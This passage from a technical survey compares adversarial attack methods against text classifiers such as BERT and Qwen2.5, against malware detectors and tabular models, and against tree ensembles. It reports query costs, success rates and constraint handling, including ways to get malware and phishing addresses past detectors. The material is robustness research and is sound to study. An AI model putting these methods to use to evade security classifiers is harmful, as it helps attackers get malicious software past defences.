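over all positions i at which they differ. The attack learns a separate βᵢ for each position from the scores. If β is 10, a different word at that position leaves the similarity at 90%, so the model expects little change in the score. If β is 0.5, the similarity falls to 14%, so one swap could change the score a great deal. The learned values therefore work as importance scores, and the attack updates them as it goes. On later passes through the text, it orders the blocks by the sum of 1/βᵢ.

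To decide which text to test, the attack computes each text's *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero improvement. A text predicted to beat the best score by 0.05, with almost no uncertainty, has an expected improvement of 0.05. A text predicted to equal the best score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has an expected improvement of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The attack tests the second text because it might score much higher than predicted, and a bad result would waste only one query.

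Lee and colleagues compared their attack with each earlier one under that attack's own rules for substitutes. The table gives results on BERT, with the average number of queries over all attacked texts, including failures. PWWS and TextFooler both use importance ranking:

| Data set and earlier attack | Earlier attack | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 57.1%, 367 queries | 77.4%, 217 |
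| AG News, TextFooler | 84.7%, 346 | 96.0%, 154 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.1%, 712 | 99.6%, 339 |
| AG News, particle swarm | 67.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 5,176 |
| IMDB, particle swarm | 100%, 113,343 | 100%, 352 |

Bayesian optimisation uses roughly half as many queries as TextFooler and succeeds more often. Particle swarm uses 322 times as many queries as Bayesian optimisation on IMDB, mostly because it wastes queries when nearly any search would succeed. Bayesian optimisation also works on a protein classifier, where a swap replaces one amino acid with another. It succeeded 99.8% of the time with 285 queries, compared with 83.8% and 619 queries for TextFooler.

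The attack uses many of its queries to reduce the number of changed words. On MR with WordNet substitutes, attacking BERT took 94 queries in total, but only 25 without this reduction (step 5). Someone who only wants to know whether a model is vulnerable could skip this step.

Query counts leave out some computation, mainly fitting the Gaussian process. The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of texts in the history, so twice as many texts take eight times as long. The attack limits this by working in blocks and fitting the model to a varied sample of each block's history. With these measures, it also found successful texts in less running time than PWWS against XLNet-large, a bigger language model, on Yelp. But Lee and colleagues did not compare it with beam search or ordinary greedy search, so its lead over those is less certain.

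### Training a generator first

All of these attacks start from scratch on each new text. An attacker with thousands of texts could instead train a network to choose the changes, which moves most of the queries into a single training run. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* tests both approaches. Greedy Attack ranks words by importance and changes a fixed number of them. Gumbel Attack trains one network to pick the positions and another to pick the new words, using Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the choices. Once trained, these networks can change a text without querying the attacked model.

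By changing two words in each IMDB review, Greedy Attack fooled a convolutional network 75% of the time and Gumbel Attack 25%. On a single graphics card, Gumbel Attack was the fastest method tested, even counting its training time averaged over the texts it attacked.

A count of model evaluations gives a rough idea of when training pays for itself. The average review has about 326 words, and both attacks choose from 500 candidate words, so Greedy Attack takes

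326 + 2 × 500 = 1,326 evaluations per review.

Gumbel Attack trains two networks, each for two passes over 25,000 reviews, which takes 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes through the attacked model. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, training uses the equivalent of 300,000 evaluations, and the attack has to run on about 230 reviews to save that many. On IMDB, the network that picks the new words was first trained on 1,000 reviews. Scoring every candidate word at two positions in each of these takes another million evaluations, which raises the number of reviews needed to about 980.

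But Gumbel Attack also succeeds only a third as often, so if we count evaluations per successful attack, the break-even points are three times as high, at about 680 reviews without the preliminary round and 2,900 with it. The estimate leaves out the work of updating the two networks. It also assumes that the attacker needs many successes and doesn't mind which texts they come from. For someone who needs to attack one particular review, Greedy Attack is clearly better.

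If the attacker has no gradients during training, the networks can learn only from exact scores for masked words and candidate substitutes, so each training review takes about as many queries as attacking it directly. Training on 1,000 reviews therefore can't save queries unless the attacker has more than 1,000 others to attack.

More recent generators have a better success rate. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a language model to rewrite texts, then checks its attempts with 48 queries per text. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it succeeded 85.5% of the time, while a search attack using 52 queries per text succeeded 67.7% of the time. The search attack that used the most queries did about as well as the generator but needed 976 per text. If training the generator took 100,000 queries, its total, including training, would fall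 below that attack's after about 108 texts.

### When the model returns only a label

When an attacker sees only the label and not a confidence score, most swaps appear to have no effect. A swap that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60% returns the same label as one that does nothing, so greedy search has no way to choose between them. Many label-only attacks therefore first change the text heavily enough to get a wrong label, then undo as many changes as they can while keeping the label wrong.

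*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and searches for a small set of words whose presence keeps the label from changing. To test a set, it keeps those words, masks others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. A multi-armed bandit method chooses which sets to test with more queries. The attack then replaces the words in the best set with near-synonyms.

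One study compared eight label-only attacks with a limit of 100 queries per text. Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of the short MR reviews, and the next best attack on 41.3%. On the longer Yelp reviews it succeeded on only 9.7%, the same as its closest rival, and on Amazon reviews it succeeded on 15.5%, while the best attack reached 16.3%. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for each task, PivotAttack had the highest success rate on all five data sets, but by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

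Text length matters far more than the choice among these attacks. Attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 32.1% of MR reviews but only 3.9% of Yelp reviews. The Yelp reviews that Belde and colleagues describe average 157 words, so 100 queries wouldn't be enough even to mask each word once.

Choosing the right words helps only modestly, as in the comparison of gradient and random order. When Liang and colleagues replaced the chosen set with random words, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR, so the attack kept at least four fifths of its original success rate on both datasets.

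Label-only attacks can also use additional queries to improve the quality of the altered text. *HQA-Attack* (2024) compares how close the altered texts stay to the originals when attacks are limited to 1,000 queries. On MR with BERT, its own attack achieved an average similarity 6.9% higher than the next best attack and changed slightly fewer words.

The newer work largely preserves the order of methods found in 2020. Neither Belde and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues include beam search or particle swarm in their main comparisons, so their results don't overturn beam search's lead when queries are plentiful. When queries are limited, however, importance ranking now has strong competition from Bayesian optimisation and, for anyone with many texts to attack, from trained generators.

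### How many swaps there are to test

None of the synonym searches needs the attacked model's gradient, and they succeed largely because they have few candidates to test. A text of 100 words with 30 synonyms each has 3,000 possible single swaps, which an attacker could test in 30 seconds at 100 queries per second. If an attack on a language model can change 20 tokens, and the model has Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, there are over 2.5 million single swaps, which would take about seven hours to test at the same speed. A greedy search would have to repeat those tests at every step.

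Ranking the positions first reduces a full run on the 100-word text to 3,100 queries, but on the language model, testing every token at just one position still takes 128,256 queries.

Random testing also becomes much less effective if the number of good swaps doesn't grow with the vocabulary. If there are ten good swaps, an attacker who tests 512 different swaps at random has an 85% chance of finding at least one among 3,000 candidates, but only a 0.2% chance among 2.5 million. If a gradient could narrow the 2.5 million down to a few thousand while keeping most of the good swaps, the chance would return to nearly 85%.

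Gradients matter most when there are many candidates and few of them help, as in the attacks on random targets. The number of candidates isn't decisive by itself, because if 1% of them help, 512 random tests will almost certainly find one however many there are. Strict synonym rules leave so few candidates that an attacker can try every swap.

### Gradients from a substitute model

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients may be able to use a substitute model's gradients instead. The simplest way is to attack the substitute with full access and then submit the results to the target, as GBDA did with GPT-2 and BERT. Gradients can also make the attack on the substitute much faster. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) describes a gradient-based synonym attack that ran nearly 20 times as fast as the next fastest one, and its altered texts also transferred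 better to other models. The baseline that lowered accuracy the most took about 970 times as long as the gradient-based attack.

Transfer isn't guaranteed, however. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* tested altered texts made for one network on others trained on the same data, including networks of a different type. Texts from Gumbel Attack worked about as well on the new networks as on the original. Texts from Greedy Attack also transferred well on Yahoo! Answers questions but lost some of their effect on IMDB reviews, possibly because Greedy Attack picks whatever works best on one text and one network, which may depend on quirks that other networks don't share. Gumbel Attack instead learns changes that work across a whole data set. But Greedy Attack starts from a much higher success rate, so it could lose more in transfer and still succeed more often on the new networks.

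These conditions were favourable because the networks had learned the same task from the same data. A substitute trained on different data may rely on different words than the target does. Two language models may also split text into different tokens, so swapping one token in the substitute can change several in the target.

A safer method, like GCG, uses the substitute's gradient only to build a shortlist and then tests the candidates on the target. The backward pass runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries, so even a small increase in the share of useful swaps saves queries overall. If 0.1% of all swaps help, random testing takes 1,000 queries on average to find one. If the substitute's gradient raises that share to 0.15% in the shortlist, the average falls to 667.

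If the substitute's gradients point away from the swaps that work on the target, the shortlist will be worse than random. The attacker can limit the damage by drawing half the candidates from the shortlist and half from all possible swaps. Even if nothing on the shortlist works, finding a useful swap then takes only about twice as many queries as random testing.

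## Malware features, tabular records and tree models

A feature vector that breaks a rule may describe a program or a loan that can't exist, whereas a sentence with an odd synonym is still a sentence. Some of these rules make gradient attacks fail completely and others hardly affect them, depending on how many values each feature can take, whether the rules link features to each other, and whether the model has a useful gradient.

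### Malware features that an attacker can only add

Removing a feature from a malicious program may break it, so Grosse and colleagues let their attack only add features. They also allowed only features that an app can gain without changes to its code, which leaves about 234,000 of the 545,333 in DREBIN. At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the detector's "benign" output with respect to every feature and turns on the allowed feature with the largest positive derivative. It stops when the label changes, when no derivative is positive, or after 20 additions.

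This attack relies on the flip estimate without testing alternatives. A run takes at most 20 backward passes, while a greedy search that tested every possible addition could need about 4.7 million queries. Across detectors with different network sizes and training mixes, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malicious apps the detector had originally caught. Grosse and colleagues didn't run the exact greedy search, so we don't know how many of the failures came from poor estimates. Success also depended on how much of the input the attacker could change. When Grosse and colleagues trained detectors only on the kinds of features the attack could add, the success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%.

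Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, compared four attacks on a detector with 22,761 on/off features. Each feature records whether a Windows program uses a particular system function. The attacks take 50 steps and keep all the program's original features:

- **dFGSM** moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction of the gradient's sign, within the range from 0 to 1. At the end, it turns on every feature above a fixed threshold.
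- **rFGSM** does the same but draws a random threshold for each feature, so a feature at 0.3 has a 30% chance of turning on.
- **BGA** flips many features at once. At each step, it picks those whose derivative is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives.
- **BCA** flips only the feature with the largest derivative at each step.

dFGSM and rFGSM are relaxations that round at the end, while BGA and BCA use flip estimates at valid inputs and return the input with the highest loss along the way. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also trained detectors on the output of each attack. The table shows the share of malicious programs that each detector missed:

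| Detector's training | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| With dFGSM | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| With rFGSM | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| With BGA | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| With BCA | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

The ordinary detector misses 8.1% of malicious programs without an attack. Rounding did not visibly weaken the attacks against it, but these attacks had no limit on how many features they could change, so turning on too many carried no penalty. The add-only rule also applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can restore any original feature after rounding without affecting the rest.

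BCA's poor result is harder to explain, because Grosse and colleagues' method also adds one feature at a time. BCA chooses each feature using the derivative of the loss, while their method uses the derivative of the benign output. If that output is a probability, both derivatives rank the features in the same order, because each is a positive multiple of the derivative of the gap between the two class scores. The methods may have differed in how many features they could add.

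Testing an adversarially trained detector against a single attack can be misleading. The detector trained with dFGSM missed only 6.4% of programs under that attack but 99.2% under Grosse and colleagues' method. Training with rFGSM gave the most robust detector, though Grosse and colleagues' method still got 35% of programs past it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this robustness to rFGSM's randomness, which exposed the detector to about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training.

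On/off features suit gradient attacks well. Each feature has only one possible swap, and all the swaps have the same length, so differences in length can't distort their ranking as they do with token embeddings.

### Features with many values

The number of combinations grows quickly as each feature takes more values. PCAA, a probabilistic attack on categorical data by Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TAO-Attack), avoids searching through them. Like GBDA, it uses Gumbel-softmax to learn a distribution for each feature, then samples valid inputs from those distributions.

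To limit the number of changes, the attack sums −ln p over all features, where p is the probability that a feature keeps its original value, and penalises totals above a threshold. A feature that is certain to stay the same adds nothing, and one with even odds of changing adds 0.69, so five features at even odds add 3.47. A single draw changes all five with probability 1/32, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of 100 draws does. PCAA tries several thresholds, draws 100 inputs for each, and succeeds if the model misclassifies any draw within the change budget.

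Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with exhaustive and greedy searches that first pick the most influential features and then change only those. The table gives success rates and average running times:

| Data, values per feature, change budget | Exhaustive | Greedy | Greedy, features picked by gradient | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records, 1,103 values, 2 changes | 81.2%, 2,028 s | 71.3%, 38 s | 63.7%, 2 s | 80.5%, 14 s |
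| AG News characters, 70 values, 4 changes | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 74.5%, 16 s | 67.5%, 0.6 s | 84.7%, 18 s |
| Gene sequences, 5 values, 3 changes | 86.6%, 1.4 s | 78.2%, 0.9 s | 70.3%, 0.03 s | 86.1%, 3.2 s |

Whether exhaustive search or PCAA is faster depends largely on how many values each feature can take. Three positions in a gene sequence have 5³ = 125 combinations, so exhaustive search is faster. Three features of an intrusion record have about 1.3 billion combinations, and exhaustive search took more than ten hours. PCAA's running time stays roughly the same as the budget grows.

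The baselines are weaker than they sound, however. With a budget of one, a search that checked the label after every possible swap would find every successful attack. On AG News at that budget, PCAA beat the exhaustive search by 46.3% to 41.2%, so the exhaustive search must have missed some, perhaps because it settled on one influential feature too early. The gradient baseline also uses gradients only to pick features, not their new values, and the comparison doesn't include beam search.

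PCAA draws each feature independently, so its draws can break constraints between features. If two columns must match and each is equally likely to hold either of two values, half the draws are invalid. With ten such pairs, only one draw in 1,024 is valid.

### Rules that link columns

Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Either number is possible alone, but no page can have both. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, list similar rules for a data set of web addresses. For instance, the host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

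A gradient step can break these rules because each column's gradient is calculated as if the other columns stayed fixed. Suppose a traffic record has columns for incoming, outgoing and total data, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. Adding the gradient to the record raises incoming plus outgoing data by 0.3 but the total by 0.4, so the total no longer equals their sum. Nearly every gradient step breaks an equality like this, while an inequality still allows movement on one side.

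The number of rules matters too. If a step independently had a 99% chance of satisfying each rule, it would satisfy all of them 87% of the time with 14 rules but less than 3% with 360.

Attackers can still use gradients in several ways. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tabular data adapt image attacks. It describes one method, FENCE, that groups related columns and updates the dependent ones whenever it changes the column with the largest gradient.

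In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (2020), Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues use a network to learn what valid records look like. The network turns a sequence of bank transactions into a continuous vector and back. The attack follows a substitute classifier's gradients in the vector space, then decodes the result. For bank data, the network learns only to insert transactions, since a customer can't delete one from the bank's records. Training on real sequences should make the output plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an exact sum or limit holds.

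CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, finds rules in the data and uses a solver to enforce them. Each rule is a list of conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. For example, two records can't have the same postcode but different cities. A gradient attack first fools the model while respecting each column's type and range. If the result breaks a rule, the solver looks for new values in a few columns that would satisfy all the rules, leaving the other columns as the attack set them. CaFA tries to change as few columns as possible in this step, because the solver's changes can make the attack fail.

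With an older kind of automatically extracted rule, their gradient attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60% in earlier work. The earlier researchers had concluded that such rules make models more robust, but part of that robustness evidently came from using a weak attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) later applied CaFA to kernel machines, another family of classifiers.

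### Gradients first, search for the rest

Simonetto and colleagues tested gradient and search attacks under the same rules. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule, based on how far the record is from satisfying it. After each step, it repairs equalities by recomputing one column from the others, so in the traffic example it would set the total to the new sum. It halves its step size when progress stalls. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

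An earlier gradient attack with the same penalties but a fixed schedule of step sizes barely worked, held back by poor optimisation as well as by the rules. On web addresses, it lowered the accuracy of the TabTransformer network from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%. Removing CAPGD's repair step mattered only on credit data, where it raised the TabNet network's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. Removing the adaptive step size raised TabNet's accuracy on hospital data from 10.2% to 42.3%.

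MOEVA, the evolutionary method in the comparison, searches for altered records that lower the score for the correct class, stay close to the original, and break fewer rules. It runs for 100 generations with 100 new records in each, or about 10,000 evaluations per attacked record. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses, and counted any result that broke a rule as a failure. The table shows TabNet's accuracy on these records and the running times:

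| Data set | Linking rules | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 14 | 93.4% | 19.3%, 8 s | 17.5%, 165 s | 11.0%, 58 s |
| Credit | 10 | 67.4% | 6.3%, 4 s | 0.8%, 68 s | 0.4%, 23 s |
| Hospital survival | 30 | 79.7% | 10.2%, 5 s | 13.9%, 77 s | 5.3%, 25 s |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 96.1% | 96.1%, 7 s | 0.0%, 157 s | 0.0%, 182 s |

CAA lowers accuracy by 67 to 96 percentage points on TabNet, which is unusually vulnerable. On STG, the most robust of the five networks, accuracy under CAA stays between 54% and 64% on the web address, credit and hospital data.

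Outside the botnet data, the gradient attack does at least as well as search overall. It reduced accuracy more than MOEVA did in 10 of 15 settings, though in one of them by only 0.2 points, and it was much faster. The two attacks also succeed on partly different records, so CAA, which combines them, does better than either alone.

On botnet traffic, CAPGD failed on every record for all five networks. These records have 756 features and must satisfy 360 rules, including one that forbids reducing the number of connections. More gradient steps didn't help CAA, but doubling the search from 100 to 200 generations lowered the accuracy of two networks, RLN and VIME, to below 40%, and 1,000 generations lowered both to zero. TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%, which could mean that they are robust or that the search still wasn't good enough. Running CAPGD before MOEVA adds little time even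 when CAPGD fails. On TabNet, CAA was 16% slower than MOEVA alone.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the comparison on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which classify new records using labelled examples supplied with them, without further training. On a data set of web addresses, CAPGD lowered TabICL's accuracy from 96.7% to 82.9%, but CAA lowered it to 20.2%, so a test with gradients alone would have made TabICL look robust. Increasing MOEVA's run from 50 to 200 generations more than halved both models' accuracy on this data set, while extra gradient steps again made little difference.

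Djilani and colleagues left out CaFA because its method of finding constraints can't handle as many as their data sets have. Solver-based repair may therefore be least practical where linked constraints most hinder gradient attacks.

### Trees, which have no useful gradient

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. A tiny change to a feature almost never changes a test's result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. CAPGD therefore can't attack such a model, but MOEVA can. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, MOEVA lowered the accuracy of the tree ensemble XGBoost from 67.9% to 10.3% on credit data and from 97.4% to 16.3% on web addresses.

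Search isn't always the best attack on trees, however. On the same credit data, MOEVA lowered a random forest's accuracy from 64.6% to 27.5%. Records made to fool VIME, a neural network, lowered it to 6.5% without any search on the forest itself, so MOEVA had clearly missed many successful attacks. Substitute gradients were less reliable on web addresses, where the best neural substitute lowered XGBoost's accuracy only to 46.6%, far less than direct search did.

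Trees also make exact attacks possible. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the attack as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. The toy model can serve as an example, because two trees can compute its true gain, F. One tree returns 0.5 if *a* is on. The other splits on *b* and then *c*, and returns 0 if neither is on, 0.2 if only *b* is on, 0.1 if only *c* is on and 2.0 if both are on.

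Let l₀, l_b, l_c and l_bc mark which of those four leaves the second tree reaches. The smallest successful attack is then the solution to:

minimise a + b + c + d

subject to

0.5a + 0.2l_b + 0.1l_c + 2.0l_bc ≥ 1,

l₀ + l_b + l_c + l_bc = 1,

l_b + l_bc = b,

l_bc ≤ c ≤ 1 − l_b,

l_c ≤ c ≤ 1 − l₀,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* must each be 0 or 1 and the leaf variables can't be negative. The first constraint makes the label change, and the others make the leaves match the features.

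The solver first relaxes the problem by letting the features take fractional values. The fractional solution with the fewest changes sets *b* and *c* to about 0.48 each, for a total of 0.95 changes. No such input exists, but the total is a lower bound, so a valid attack needs at least one change. The solver then considers both values of *b*. With *b* off, the gain can't exceed 0.6, so no attack works. With *b* on, the smallest fractional total is 1.44 changes, so a valid attack needs at least two. Turning on *b* and *c* takes exactly two, so the solver has proved that two is the minimum.

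Greedy search without a change budget turns on *a*, *b* and then *c*, so it needs three changes. Someone who relied on it would overestimate the model's robustness. A heuristic attack shows only that some number of changes is enough, while the exact method also proves that no smaller number would work. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports no solution, no adversarial example exists.

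Linear rules fit easily into the program. For example, requiring exactly one of several on/off features to be on adds one equation. A rule that multiplies columns together doesn't fit directly.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. Their tree ensembles misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images. But they were easier to fool than any other model in the comparison, including a neural network, so the lack of a gradient does not by itself protect a model.

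They also developed a fast greedy attack that computes the exact effect of every single-feature change in one pass through the trees. In an ensemble of 1,000 trees with four levels of splits, an ordinary prediction checks 4,000 splits, and this pass checks at most 15,000. The pass is roughly the tree equivalent of a neural network's backward pass, but its scores for single changes are exact.

Finding any input that gets a chosen label from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so the exact method can't always finish. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore sets a time limit for each attack and describes a faster alternative, Veritas, which searches a graph built from the trees' leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues had the same problem with an ensemble they had trained on more than 11 million examples from their greedy attack. The exact solver was still running after a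 day, so they restarted it from the greedy attack's answer and took the best result after an hour, which is only an upper bound on the number of changes needed. By that measure, the ensemble was the hardest of their models to fool by changing a few pixels, but it had become easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.
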